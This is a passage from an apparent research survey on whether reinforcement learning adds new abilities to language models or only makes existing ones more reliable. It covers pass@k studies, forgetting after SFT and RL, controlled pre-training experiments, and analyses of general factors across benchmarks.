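| Only before RL | 62 | 113 |
| Neither | 127 | 666 |

After reinforcement learning, the model solved 48 problems it hadn't solved before, but it no longer solved 175 that it had. Some of these changes are due to chance, since a rare success can appear in one sample and not in the next. But chance alone would produce roughly equal gains and losses, so the model's coverage almost certainly shrank.

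The ProRL model was much more reliable than the earlier version. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, first-try accuracy rose from 12% to 96%, although both versions solved every puzzle when given 2,048 attempts. On puzzles about counting animals' legs, first-try accuracy rose from 4% to 28%, but with 1,024 attempts the earlier version solved 40% and the ProRL model 30%. On three kinds of puzzle, the ProRL model was still ahead at the largest number of attempts. One was BoxNet, the box-moving puzzle on which Cheng and colleagues' models also improved after training only on mathematics.

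ProRL's starting model had already learned long reasoning by imitating DeepSeek-R1, so this comparison shows what RL added after imitation. A weaker starting model may have more to gain. When Wu and colleagues tested an OLMo model with 1 billion weights on mathematics, RL made 83 problems newly solvable and the model lost the ability to solve 104 others, so gains and losses were much closer than in the ProRL comparison.

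They also trained the same Qwen model on the same mathematics dataset by SFT and by RL. On Minerva, the RL model solved more problems with one attempt (40.8% against 36.0%), but the SFT model solved more with 256 attempts (66.9% against 55.2%). SFT matched or exceeded the base model's coverage on all six mathematics tests, while RL reduced it on four. Huan and colleagues found that SFT on mathematics badly damaged other skills, so SFT can help a model solve more problems in the subject it is trained on while making it worse at others.

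RL can add abilities even when the total number of problems a model can solve does not rise. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that a model had failed in all 256 attempts before RL. Some became solvable during training, but the model increasingly lost the ability to solve others. When the researchers trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

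### Primacy bias as a reconciliation

*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., November 2026) proposes an explanation for these conflicting results. Primacy bias is a network's tendency to keep relying on what it learned first. Nguyen and colleagues argue that RL mostly improves performance on problems a model already handles well. They argue that training on hard problems can improve the model further, but that too much of it makes the model forget how to solve easy ones.

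They began with a network that recognises handwritten digits. In pre-training, they made the most common digit about 16 times as frequent as the rarest. They then trained the network with GRPO, rewarding it for naming the right digit. Training on common digits or an even mixture reduced pass@k. Training on rare digits raised it at first, then reduced it as the network forgot the common ones. A network that started from random weights showed no drop in pass@k, which suggests that pre-training caused the drop. But a network can find the right answer among ten digits by guessing, so the experiment doesn't test the main difficulty of exploration in language models.

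For language models, they tested how far RL moves a network from its starting point. If the weights change little enough, a straight-line approximation predicts the new outputs:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

Here θ₀ and θ are the weights before and after training, and ∇f measures how the output responds to small changes in them. A network that the approximation describes well is mostly reusing features it already had. The KL divergence between the approximation's predictions and the real model's (zero means they are identical) was between 0.04 and 0.13 for four RL models, and 12.7 and 17.9 for two SFT models. This fits the evidence that very small weight updates can hold what a model learns from RL. The comparison is loose, though, because the models came from different developers, whose training runs differed in much more than whether they used RL or SFT.

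The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics problems sorted by how often the model solved them. These are the percentages solved within 128 attempts.

| Training for 512 steps | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8 | 53.9 | 94.3 |
| All problems | 67.9 | 48.8 | 93.2 |
| Easy problems | 66.4 | 49.2 | 92.5 |
| Hard problems | 69.9 | 53.0 | 94.5 |

Training on hard problems clearly preserved coverage better than training on easy ones or a mixture. The evidence that it extended coverage is weak, because coverage rose by 0.2 points on MATH-500, or one problem in 500, and fell by almost a point on Minerva.

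When Nguyen and colleagues extended the hard-problem run to 2,048 steps, pass@k fell overall but kept rising on problems the original model had never solved. These problems were chosen because the original model failed every attempt in one sample, so a second sample from the same model would probably contain a few successes even without training. Training on hard problems helped much more on this group than training on all problems did, which is better evidence of a real gain.

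This could explain the disagreement. Suppose RL makes a model solve 10% of the problems it used to miss and fail 5% of those it used to solve. If it originally solved 90 of 100 test problems, it would gain 1 and lose 4.5. If it originally solved 20, it would gain 8 and lose 1. The same training would therefore look harmful in a subject the model already knew well and helpful in an unfamiliar one.

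Wu and colleagues' counts support only part of this account. The ProRL model solved about 7% of the mathematics problems that its starting model had missed and about 6% of the missed problems in other areas, so it gained more outside mathematics mainly because more problems there were unsolved. But it lost 10% of the starting model's successes outside mathematics and only 4% in mathematics. If forgetting mattered less on unfamiliar tasks, we would expect the opposite.

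The effect of longer training is also unsettled. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) found that RL narrows a model's range early and can widen it later, while Nguyen and colleagues found that the range widened first and then narrowed in their runs on hard problems.

### Depth when the pre-training is known

Outsiders don't know exactly what text a released model was trained on, so a skill that seems new after RL may have been learned in pre-training. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by generating all the training text themselves. They pre-trained a model with 100 million weights on 10 billion tokens of arithmetic word problems. A typical problem says that the number of lions in one zoo equals the number of elephants in another plus some amount, and asks for a total.

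Each pre-training problem took 2 to 10 operations to solve. The researchers then ran RL on about 200,000 problems from one range of lengths at a time. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was right, which rules out lucky guesses.

On problems of 2 to 10 operations, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128, so it only improved reliability. RL on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the original model could sometimes solve, raised pass@128 on them by up to 42 points. The same training also helped with problems of 15 to 20 operations, longer than any the model had trained on. RL on problems of 17 to 20 operations achieved little, because the model almost never solved one and so had little to learn from. RL therefore added depth when the training problems were hard for the model but still within its reach, a range Zhang and colleagues call the edge of competence.

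This offers a different explanation of Yue and colleagues' result. Ordinary mathematics tests may resemble the problems of 2 to 10 operations, which were already familiar to the model, so RL had little to add beyond reliability.

RL improved performance on long problems more when pre-training had included more hard problems. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues varied the share of the hardest problems in the pre-training text and then applied the same RL. On problems of 15 to 20 operations, RL raised pass@128 by 5.9 points when the share was 0.1%, 22.1 points when it was 20%, and 25.8 points when it was 50%. They conclude that the benefit of RL tapers off as pre-training covers more, but on the longest problems the gain was largest at the 50% share.

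They also tested whether more detailed feedback helps, which is relevant to Ord's argument about scarce information. Rewarding correct steps as well as the final answer raised pass@1 on the longest problems from 5.6% to as much as 9.9%. Part of this gain comes from the scoring, since the test also required every step to be correct. But the model improved on problems longer than those it practised, so more detailed feedback can add some depth.

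Larger models show similar gains in depth. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of mathematics problems so that the second needed the answer to the first, then tested models on chains of three problems. A model with 4 billion weights scored 69.4% after RL on the pairs, compared with 40.3% after RL on single problems. For a model with 30 billion weights, the scores were 78.4% and 58.5%. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) found that what a model learned from RL on a number puzzle carried over to larger puzzles and to arrangements of steps it hadn't practised.

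However, a model may need to see examples of combined skills before RL can improve its ability to combine them. In *Select and Improve* (2026), RL extended a model's ability from chains of two sub-problems to chains of three to five only if the model had first seen some two-part examples in SFT. Without them, it didn't improve at all, although it could do each part separately. *OMEGA* (2025) also found that models usually failed to combine two mathematical skills after RL on each one, and that accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that needed a new strategy.

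### Breadth when the pre-training is known

To study breadth, Zhang and colleagues changed the setting of the problems from animals in zoos to teachers in schools while keeping the arithmetic the same. Pre-training covered zoo problems of every length from 2 to 20 operations. In most of the runs below, the only school problems in pre-training were the simplest ones, with two operations. The researchers varied the share of school problems in pre-training and in RL, then measured pass@128 on school problems.

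| School problems in pre-training | School problems in RL | Result on school problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | RL fails to generalise |
| 0.1%, simplest only | 50% | RL fails to generalise |
| 1% or 10%, simplest only | 50% | Gains of up to 60 points, even on the longest problems |
| 1%, simplest only | 0% or 1% | Very little improvement |
| 1%, simplest only | 10% | Gain of more than 76 points |
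| 0.1%, all lengths | 0% | Substantial improvement |

The first three rows show that RL needs some exposure in pre-training even for skills it trains directly. They don't measure transfer in the usual sense, because half of the RL problems were about schools. When the model had too little exposure to schools in pre-training, 100,000 school problems in RL weren't enough. With 1% exposure, it could combine what it knew about schools with the longer reasoning it had learned from zoos.

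The rows with no school problems in RL do test transfer. RL on zoo problems alone did little for school problems when pre-training had included only the simplest ones. It helped substantially when pre-training had included school problems of all lengths, even though they made up only a tenth as much of the text. This suggests that the kind of school problems in pre-training mattered as well as their share of the text.

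By analogy, RL on mathematics might help a model with contracts if its pre-training included long legal arguments as well as definitions of legal terms. That would explain why RL often helps with subjects common in pre-training text and does little for obscure ones. But replacing lions with teachers is a much smaller change than moving from mathematics to law, which requires different reasoning.

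### What chess shows about the returns to RL

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (July 2026), Shen, Li and colleagues used chess to measure how pre-training affects what RL can achieve. They trained models with 5 million to 1 billion weights to predict the moves in human games. They then used SFT to teach the models to write out possible continuations before choosing a move. Finally, they trained the models with RL on chess puzzles, giving a reward of 1 if every move was right and 0 otherwise.

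Across 36 combinations of pre-training and RL, they summarised the results as

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C₀)

where R is the share of puzzles solved at the first attempt, L is the pre-training loss (average prediction error), N is the number of weights, T is the number of pre-training tokens, C is the computing power for RL and C₀ is a fixed reference amount. The function f gives the score at that reference amount, and g gives the gain from each tenfold increase in RL.

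Models with lower pre-training loss scored higher after RL. The rank correlation between loss and score reached 0.99 in magnitude, where 1 would be a perfect ordering. Models with more pre-training data also improved faster during RL, and model size had a smaller effect.

The best split of computing power between pre-training and RL depended on the total. For a model with 20 million weights, RL's share in the best runs rose from 5% to 32% as the total grew. For the larger models, RL raised pass@16 only slightly, and more pre-training often worked better.

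Shen and colleagues knew the best move in each position and the probability the model gave it, so they could also examine how these scores arose. On easy puzzles, RL mostly raised the probability of correct moves that were already likely. On hard ones, it sometimes brought a correct move with a probability below 5% into the model's top three, but it also made wrong moves more likely. These two effects partly cancel in pass@16.

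A move that a model already finds 4% of the time isn't really new, since a few dozen attempts would usually produce it. But a puzzle may need several such moves in a row. If each of three moves has an independent 4% chance, the model solves the puzzle about once in 15,600 attempts. If reinforcement learning raises each chance to 60%, the model solves it 22% of the time. Making individual steps more reliable can therefore, in practice, give a model a new ability on the whole task. The same should be true of long programming jobs, so the distinction between adding abilities and improving reliability is less clear than the debate suggests.

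The chess models trained on chess in every stage, so their results don't show whether skills transfer between subjects. The researchers repeated the scaling analysis on a language model with 1 billion weights, using 14 versions pre-trained on 10 billion to 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematical text. Versions with more pre-training again scored higher after RL and improved faster.

### From toy worlds to the largest models

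These small experiments can establish causes. When Zhang and colleagues change only the share of school problems in pre-training and RL stops working, the missing exposure to those problems must be the cause. The experiments can also refute the universal claim that RL only makes familiar answers more reliable, since RL raised pass@128 on problems longer than any in pre-training.

They can't show how often this happens in a frontier model, which may have 10,000 times as many weights and was trained on text about nearly everything. Such a model might have so many partly learned skills that almost every subject includes tasks at the edge of its competence, where RL can add abilities. Or it might have learned common subjects so well already that RL mostly makes it more reliable there. Testing this would require the model as it was before RL, which the leading companies rarely release.

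The 1% threshold is especially hard to apply to large models. One percent of 10 billion tokens is 100 million, which would be only 0.001% of the roughly 10 trillion tokens that Ord estimates for GPT-4. If the amount of text matters, even fairly obscure subjects could pass the threshold in a large model. But most subjects would fall below it if the share matters, and RL would have little to build on outside the most common ones. Zhang and colleagues varied the share while keeping the total fixed, so their results fit either possibility.

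## Whether further training erodes what pre-training taught

Training can also make a model narrower by erasing abilities it already has. Some of the released models that Hu and colleagues tested got worse at subjects their RL hadn't covered. Large models seem to lose little of their knowledge in post-training unless the data are narrow, and in controlled experiments RL usually causes less forgetting than SFT. But a model that forgets little may not have learned anything new outside its training tasks.

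### Counting what a model forgets

An average score can hide forgetting, because a model that loses the answers to ten questions and learns the answers to ten others keeps the same average. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares models' answers question by question before and after training. It counts a question as forgotten if the answer went from right to wrong, and as gained if it went from wrong to right.

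Most of their tests are multiple-choice, so some of these changes are only lucky guesses. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or picks one of the k options at random. If its accuracy is a before training and b afterwards, the share of questions it should guess right the first time and miss the second time is

(1 − a)(1 − b) / (k − 1)

With four options and 70% accuracy both times, this is 0.3 × 0.3 / 3 = 3%. If 10% of answers went from right to wrong, the corrected forgetting rate is 10% − 3% = 7%.

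They applied this to nearly 30 pairs of models and about 100 groups of questions. The table gives some of the overall results as percentages of all questions. Instruction tuning is the stage that teaches a base model to respond to requests.

| Training | Model | Weights (billions) | Forgotten | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More pre-training, on code | Qwen2.5-Coder | 32 | 6.4 | 5.1 |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5-Instruct | 32 | 6.7 | 8.2 |
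| RL for reasoning | QwQ | 32 | 5.4 | 10.3 |
| SFT on DeepSeek-R1's solutions | R1-Distill-Qwen | 32 | 6.0 | 10.0 |
| SFT on reasoning in many subjects | OpenThinker2 | 32 | 2.9 | 5.3 |
| More RL on an already trained model | Intellect-2 | 32 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| SFT on code reasoning | Nemotron Code Reasoning | 14 | 14.9 | 5.8 |
| Post-training for mathematics, including RL | Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct | 7 | 21.4 | 6.7 |
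| SFT on mathematics solutions | OpenMath2 | 8 | 28.8 | 4.2 |

No single training stage clearly causes the most forgetting. The largest losses follow training on mathematics or code alone, but those models are also smaller, and smaller models tend to forget more. Harmon and colleagues found no systematic difference between RL and SFT. QwQ and R1-Distill-Qwen offer the closest comparison because both started from the same base model, and their results are nearly identical.

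The losses were also uneven across subjects. QwQ forgot 15.7% of the questions in a group called "culture" and 13.2% in one called "knowledge", but only 3.1% in the liberal arts and 2.2% in science and technology. The two high figures don't show that RL erased QwQ's knowledge of the world, because the "culture" group consists of two tests, one on sports and one on recommending films, and "knowledge" includes counting objects and answering questions about short stories. History, law and geography belong to the liberal arts, where QwQ gained more than it lost. Instruction tuning of the same base model caused similar losses in "culture" and "knowledge", so those losses aren't specific to RL.

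Some of the forgetting is a failure to give the answer in the right form. Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct often ignored the instructions and sometimes wrote random text in several languages. The code models put answers inside Python programs, or gave a number when the question asked for a letter. When Harmon and colleagues used another language model to find the intended answers, Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct showed less forgetting. Base models also saw worked examples in the prompt, while the later models got only instructions, which could make some abilities look lost when they were only harder to bring out.

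### RL's Razor

Released models differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to isolate the effect of the training method. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) ran a more controlled comparison. They trained a Qwen model with 3 billion weights on one new task at a time: mathematics, chemistry questions or calling software tools. For each task, they tried dozens of settings for SFT and RL to compare models that had learned the task equally well. They then tested the models on common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness, instruction following and Python.

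Older skills stayed nearly unchanged when a model learned a new one through reinforcement learning (RL), but got worse with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), most sharply after training on mathematics. A robot-control model trained to pick up a can showed the same difference in how well it could still open and close drawers.

Shenfeld and colleagues explain this by how far training moves a model from where it started. They measure the distance with KL divergence. If p(y) is the base model's probability of giving answer y and q(y) is the trained model's, then

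D(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log₂ (p(y) / q(y))

Suppose the base model answers a question "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20% of the time. If training leaves these probabilities unchanged, the divergence is zero. If training changes them to 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.1) = 0.06 bits. If training reverses them, to 20% and 80%, the divergence is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 bits.

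They found that KL divergence on the new task predicts forgetting on the old ones. In a small network that learned to tell even digits from odd ones, it accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about recognising clothes. Measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for 34% to 58%. In the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71%, so it predicts forgetting well but leaves some variation unexplained, perhaps only because of measurement noise.

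RL keeps the divergence small because the model learns from its own answers. Suppose a model solves a problem by method A in 60% of attempts, solves it by method B in 10%, and fails in 30%. Rewarding success removes the failures but, as in Cheng and colleagues' theory, keeps A and B in their original proportions, at 86% and 14%. This is the closest always-correct model to the base model, at a distance of log₂(1/0.7) = 0.51 bits. SFT on solutions that all use method B would make the model just as accurate but move it log₂(1/0.1) = 3.3 bits. Both distances are D(q‖p), which weights each answer by the trained model's probability. That version of the divergence predicted forgetting almost as well in the small network. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that RL finds the closest solution under simplified conditions, which real networks don't fully meet.

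Two further experiments support this explanation. Unlike SFT, RL also discourages wrong answers, so Shenfeld and colleagues tested a version that trained the model only on its own correct answers. The model forgot roughly as little as with ordinary RL, while training on both good and bad answers from other models caused roughly as much forgetting as SFT. The researchers also gave the small network SFT labels chosen to be as close as possible to its original predictions, and it forgot even less than with RL. The advantage therefore comes from the answers used in training, which fits Huan and colleagues' finding that training a model on its own outputs does less harm.

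*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) identifies the tokens in SFT data that seem to cause forgetting. These tokens contradict a confident prediction by the model, and they rarely occur in text the model wrote itself. Leaving them out of training nearly eliminated forgetting on the paper's benchmarks.

The source of the solutions also mattered when Cheng and colleagues used SFT to train Gemma and a smaller Qwen model on mathematics solutions from a larger Qwen model. Gemma got worse at everything they tested outside mathematics, while the smaller Qwen model improved on some of the knowledge and planning tests. They suggest the results differed because the solutions were closer to what the smaller Qwen model would have written itself.

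### Where RL still forgets

The distance a model moves on a new task can be a poor guide to how well it still performs on very different old ones. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models that handle images on a sequence of recent tasks, including medical questions, navigation, geometry and financial charts. They found that RL caused substantial forgetting of the earlier tasks. They argue that RL looked safer in previous studies because those studies used old datasets, which the models may have seen in pre-training, or tasks that were very similar to each other.

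They also prove a limit on how much an old skill can deteriorate:

change in average reward on the old task ≤ B √(H × D / 2)

Here B is the difference between the highest and lowest possible reward, H is the maximum length of an answer in tokens, and D is the average KL divergence per token on the old task. The limit depends on how much the model's behavior changes on the old task. Even if RL on geometry barely changes a model's answers to geometry questions, it may change its answers about medicine a good deal. GRPO's usual penalty for drifting is based on the divergence on the new task, and in these experiments it slowed learning without preventing forgetting.

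*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which RL preserved more of a model's old abilities than SFT despite a larger KL divergence. This is weak evidence against RL's Razor because the researchers tested only one small model, ran RL after SFT instead of comparing the two separately, and measured divergence on old tasks, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues' rule uses divergence on the new task.

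### The same game with different rules

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models learn a task or only the version they practised. In its card game, the model receives four cards and must write an arithmetic expression that equals 24, using each card once. During training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10. In the test, they counted as 11, 12 and 13, as stated in the prompt. In a second task, the model followed directions through city streets. It practised with compass directions, such as "north", and then had to use "left" and "right".

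Each task had a text version and an image version. In the image versions, Chu and colleagues also changed the images between training and testing. They trained on black cards and tested on red ones, or trained in New York and tested in other cities. They first gave a Llama model with 11 billion weights some SFT, then continued with either more SFT or RL, using the same amount of computing power for each. All figures are percentages.

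| What changed in the test | Before further training | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card values, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Type of directions, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Type of directions, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Colour of the cards | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| City | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

RL improved every score, while SFT lowered them all. The gains from RL were largest when only the images changed. With new card values, RL added only 3 or 4 points, and the model still failed about 85% of the time. These are also all cases of transfer within a task, which is much easier than transfer from mathematics to law.

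RL also needed a suitable starting point. Without SFT, the model rambled so much that the checker couldn't find an answer to reward. After too much SFT, the model kept applying the old card values, and RL couldn't correct this.

### Giving SFT more varied data

A later paper, *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025), attributes much of SFT's apparent memorisation to prompts that never changed during training. When the training data included varied prompts and step-by-step reasoning, SFT matched RL on the two tasks the paper studied.

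Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, studied the effect of the amount of training data. In a typical comparison, SFT gets one correct solution per problem, while RL learns from many attempts. They trained a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on mathematics and tested it on 12 sets of general reasoning tasks. RL raised its average score on those tasks from 33.8% to 43.8%, and SFT on one solution per problem did worse than RL. When they gave SFT as many attempts as RL had used, about 138,000, it did about as well as RL. About 98,000 of those attempts had wrong final answers, but they may have contained useful steps. Larger training sets also covered more of the rare ways to solve a problem, which Hou and colleagues think helped the model on other tasks.

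The best mixture did better than RL. It took 90% of its attempts from the RL-trained model and 10% from a stronger Qwen model. This is good evidence that SFT can generalise, but producing the mixture still required running RL first.

The ten-point gain from RL may also overstate how much the model's reasoning improved. On MMLU-Pro, the 14-subject exam, the model went from 9.2% to 45.7%. Most questions have ten options, so the first score is below chance, and Ma and colleagues had measured 47.7% for a Qwen base model of the same size before any RL. RL probably taught the model to present its answers properly, and much of the "general reasoning" credited to RL may have been there already.

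### Keeping old breadth and adding new breadth

A comparison with SFT can make RL's benefits look broader than they are, as with Huan and colleagues' results on following instructions. In the text version of Chu and colleagues' navigation task, RL finished 90.5 points ahead of SFT when the type of directions changed. RL improved on the starting model by 11 points, and the rest of the gap came from SFT making the model worse.

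Low forgetting alone doesn't show that RL makes a model more broadly capable. A model that receives no further training forgets nothing and has a KL divergence of zero, but it also learns nothing. Intellect-2 comes close to this, since it forgot 1.3% of the questions and gained 1.4%. To show that RL adds breadth, a study has to find improvement over the starting model on tasks that RL didn't cover.

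QwQ does not clearly provide that evidence. It gained 13.8% of the science and technology questions and forgot only 2.2%, but it started from a base model, and Harmon and colleagues conclude that much of the improvement in such cases comes from following instructions better. Models that already followed instructions before this training are a better test. One of them, LIMO, learned by SFT from a small set of worked solutions. It gained 35% of the questions in written mathematics but only about 5% in the liberal arts, where it also forgot 2%.

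Ord's hypothesis is about whether RL adds new breadth, so it is compatible with all the findings in RL's Razor. For example, RL could preserve everything a model learned in pre-training and make it far better at mathematics without improving anything else.

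## Whether benchmark scores still rise together

If RL on mathematics and programming improved little else, newer models would improve much faster in those subjects than in others. A model's score in one subject would then be a poorer guide to its scores elsewhere, as Ord predicts. In published results, models that do well on one benchmark still tend to do well on most others. This is weaker evidence of broad gains than it seems, because scores would also rise together if developers trained models for each subject separately.

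### Correlation and principal components

Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores move together. It is 1 if they rise in perfect step, 0 if a high score on one test is no guide to the other, and −1 if one falls exactly as the other rises. If model i scores xᵢ on one test and yᵢ on another, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all models, the correlation is

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²)

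The scores below are invented.

| Model | Released | Mathematics | Programming | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2023 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| B | 2023 | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| C | 2025 | 70 | 80 | 50 |
| D | 2025 | 80 | 70 | 40 |

Mathematics and programming scores have a correlation of 2,400 / 2,600 = 0.92, and law scores have a correlation of 0 with both. A rank correlation uses only the order of the models. That order is D, C, B, A in mathematics and C, D, A, B in programming, which gives a rank correlation of 0.6.

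With dozens of tests there are hundreds of pairs, so researchers summarise them with principal component analysis. They put every test on the same scale and look for the weighted sum of scores that varies most from model to model. In this table it is mathematics and programming in equal parts, with no weight on law. This first component holds 64% of the variation in scores, and law forms a second component with 33%. If law had also had a correlation of 0.92 with the other two, the first component would have held 95%. When K tests all have the same correlation r with one another, its share is

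(1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

Even four unrelated tests therefore give a first component with 25% of the variation, and chance makes that share larger when there are few models. If the first component gives every test a positive weight, it is a general factor, a single dimension that tends to rise with the score on every test. Narrow RL should weaken that factor and produce a pattern more like the invented table, with the trained subjects in one component and the rest in another.

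### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Epoch AI relies on a general factor to compare models that never took the same tests. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks into one number per model, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope, which sets how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model should score 50% when its capability equals the difficulty. Epoch AI estimates all these numbers together from the published scores. When the same models have been tested on two benchmarks, their scores show which is harder, and a chain of such overlaps allows a 2023 model to be compared with a 2026 one.

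The scale is arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. WeirdML, a test of machine-learning programming, and the ARC-AGI puzzles both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a steeper slope (0.21, compared with 0.08 for WeirdML). A model that improves from 140 to 150 should therefore go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, found that estimated capability rose roughly in a straight line over time, even though the calculation doesn't use release dates or computing power.

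The index gives each model a single capability score, so it can't represent a model that has improved at mathematics alone. Such a model's index score would rise slightly, and its results would be higher than that score predicts in mathematics and lower elsewhere. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may get low scores despite being very capable in their own field.

The index also has separate versions for mathematics and software engineering. A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does better at mathematics than its other results would suggest. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that these versions can't show whether mathematics has pulled ahead since 2024, because the method stretches each subject's scale so that it rises at the same pace as the general index. This removes any long-term difference between subjects, though the scores can still reveal a sudden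 jump, or a family of models that has moved from behind to ahead in a subject.

### How closely the scores agree

Epoch AI calculated rank correlations among 17 benchmarks, sorted into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. So a model's rank on a coding test predicts its rank on a mathematics test almost as well as its rank on another coding test. But some pairs of benchmarks had only five models in common, so many of the individual correlations are very uncertain.

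In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Burnham looked for patterns in scores beyond the general factor. The analysis covered benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component accounted for about half the variation and gave similar positive weights to all its main benchmarks, which ranged from graduate-level science to fixing software bugs.

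The second component was much smaller and barely distinguishable from what random data would produce. It had positive weights on agent tasks, such as operating a computer or doing office work in a simulated company, and negative weights on video questions, visual puzzles and the hardest mathematics. Anthropic made the five models that scored highest on this component, and OpenAI made the five that scored lowest.

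Whatever this component reflects, it separates Anthropic's models from OpenAI's better than it separates models trained before the shift to RL from those trained after it. The Anthropic end includes both Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024 before o1, and Claude Opus 4. The OpenAI end includes both GPT-4o, which answers without a long chain of reasoning, and GPT-5, which can reason at length.

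Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, tested how well benchmarks agree by using some scores to predict others. They collected 2,604 public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, leaving more than three-quarters of the possible scores missing. At least 51 of the models were reasoning models. The best predictions came from describing each model with two numbers. The first was general capability, which moved predicted scores on all 133 benchmarks in the same direction.

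Their hardest test used 27 newer models. For each one, they built the predictor from data that preceded the model's release, gave it five of the model's scores and had it predict the rest. Half the predictions were within 4.83 percentage points of the actual score. This counts against a strong version of Ord's forecast, since a few benchmark results still predicted many others well, even well into the RL era. However, the scores were mostly for mathematics, coding, agent tasks and factual knowledge, so the test gives little evidence about other work, such as writing hospital discharge letters.

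The second number is harder to interpret. It separates coding and long documents from competition mathematics and web research by agents, whereas Burnham's second component put agents and mathematics on opposite sides. Several benchmarks at one end are from 2026 and several at the other are much older, so the number may partly reflect which tests were current when a model came out. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such disagreements between studies to changing collections of models and to sets of benchmarks that cover too few kinds of task.

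The size of the first component also depends on which models and benchmarks are included. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on 10 benchmarks. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found 78% to 90% in the parts of their grid with no missing scores, but one of those parts had 13 benchmarks and only six models. Burnham's figure was lower, at about half, but it came from a different mix of tests and models, so it doesn't mean that skills had become less correlated.

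### The deep world and the contingent world

Burnham describes two worlds that could produce a general factor. In the "deep" world, one ability governs how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated, and a developer who raises it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and improving each takes separate work. Customers want models that can do many things, so developers do all of that work for every release.

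Suppose three successive models score 40, 50 and 60 in both accounting and chemistry. Each new model may be better at both because it reasons better, or because one team bought accounting tasks and another bought chemistry tasks to train each release. The correlation between the two subjects is exactly 1 in either case, so we can't identify the cause from these six scores alone.

Burnham sees signs of both worlds in the history of AI. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which could only play Go, fits the contingent world. The broad gains of early language models looked more like the deep world, although the wide range of their training text could also explain much of those gains.

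Burnham takes the "Claudiness" component as a little evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, but its models of the time were not exceptional at advanced mathematics, so its work on agents had apparently not carried over very far. Burnham admits that this evidence is weak, because the component was barely significant and a second dimension could exist even if most abilities did have a common cause.

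If RL operates in a contingent world, higher scores on the usual benchmarks are little evidence of how well models perform on tasks that developers haven't targeted. Progress could still look general for years because, as Burnham points out, developers could keep raising scores on every benchmark as long as they had enough data and computing power to produce each gain separately.

### The general factor before and after reasoning models

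*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) makes the strongest claim that skills have started to separate. Krakauer collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, divided them into four periods and looked for a general factor in each. To be included, a model needed scores on all four tests: the MMLU exam, two sets of mathematics problems (GSM8K and MATH) and the Python problems of HumanEval.

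| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The last period begins with OpenAI's o1, and the fall from 92% to 64% looks like what narrow RL would cause. Krakauer suggests that a second factor was emerging, which separated searching at length for an answer from recalling a wide range of facts. But the last period includes only four models, too few for the statistical test used on the other results, and Krakauer says the split can't be confirmed.

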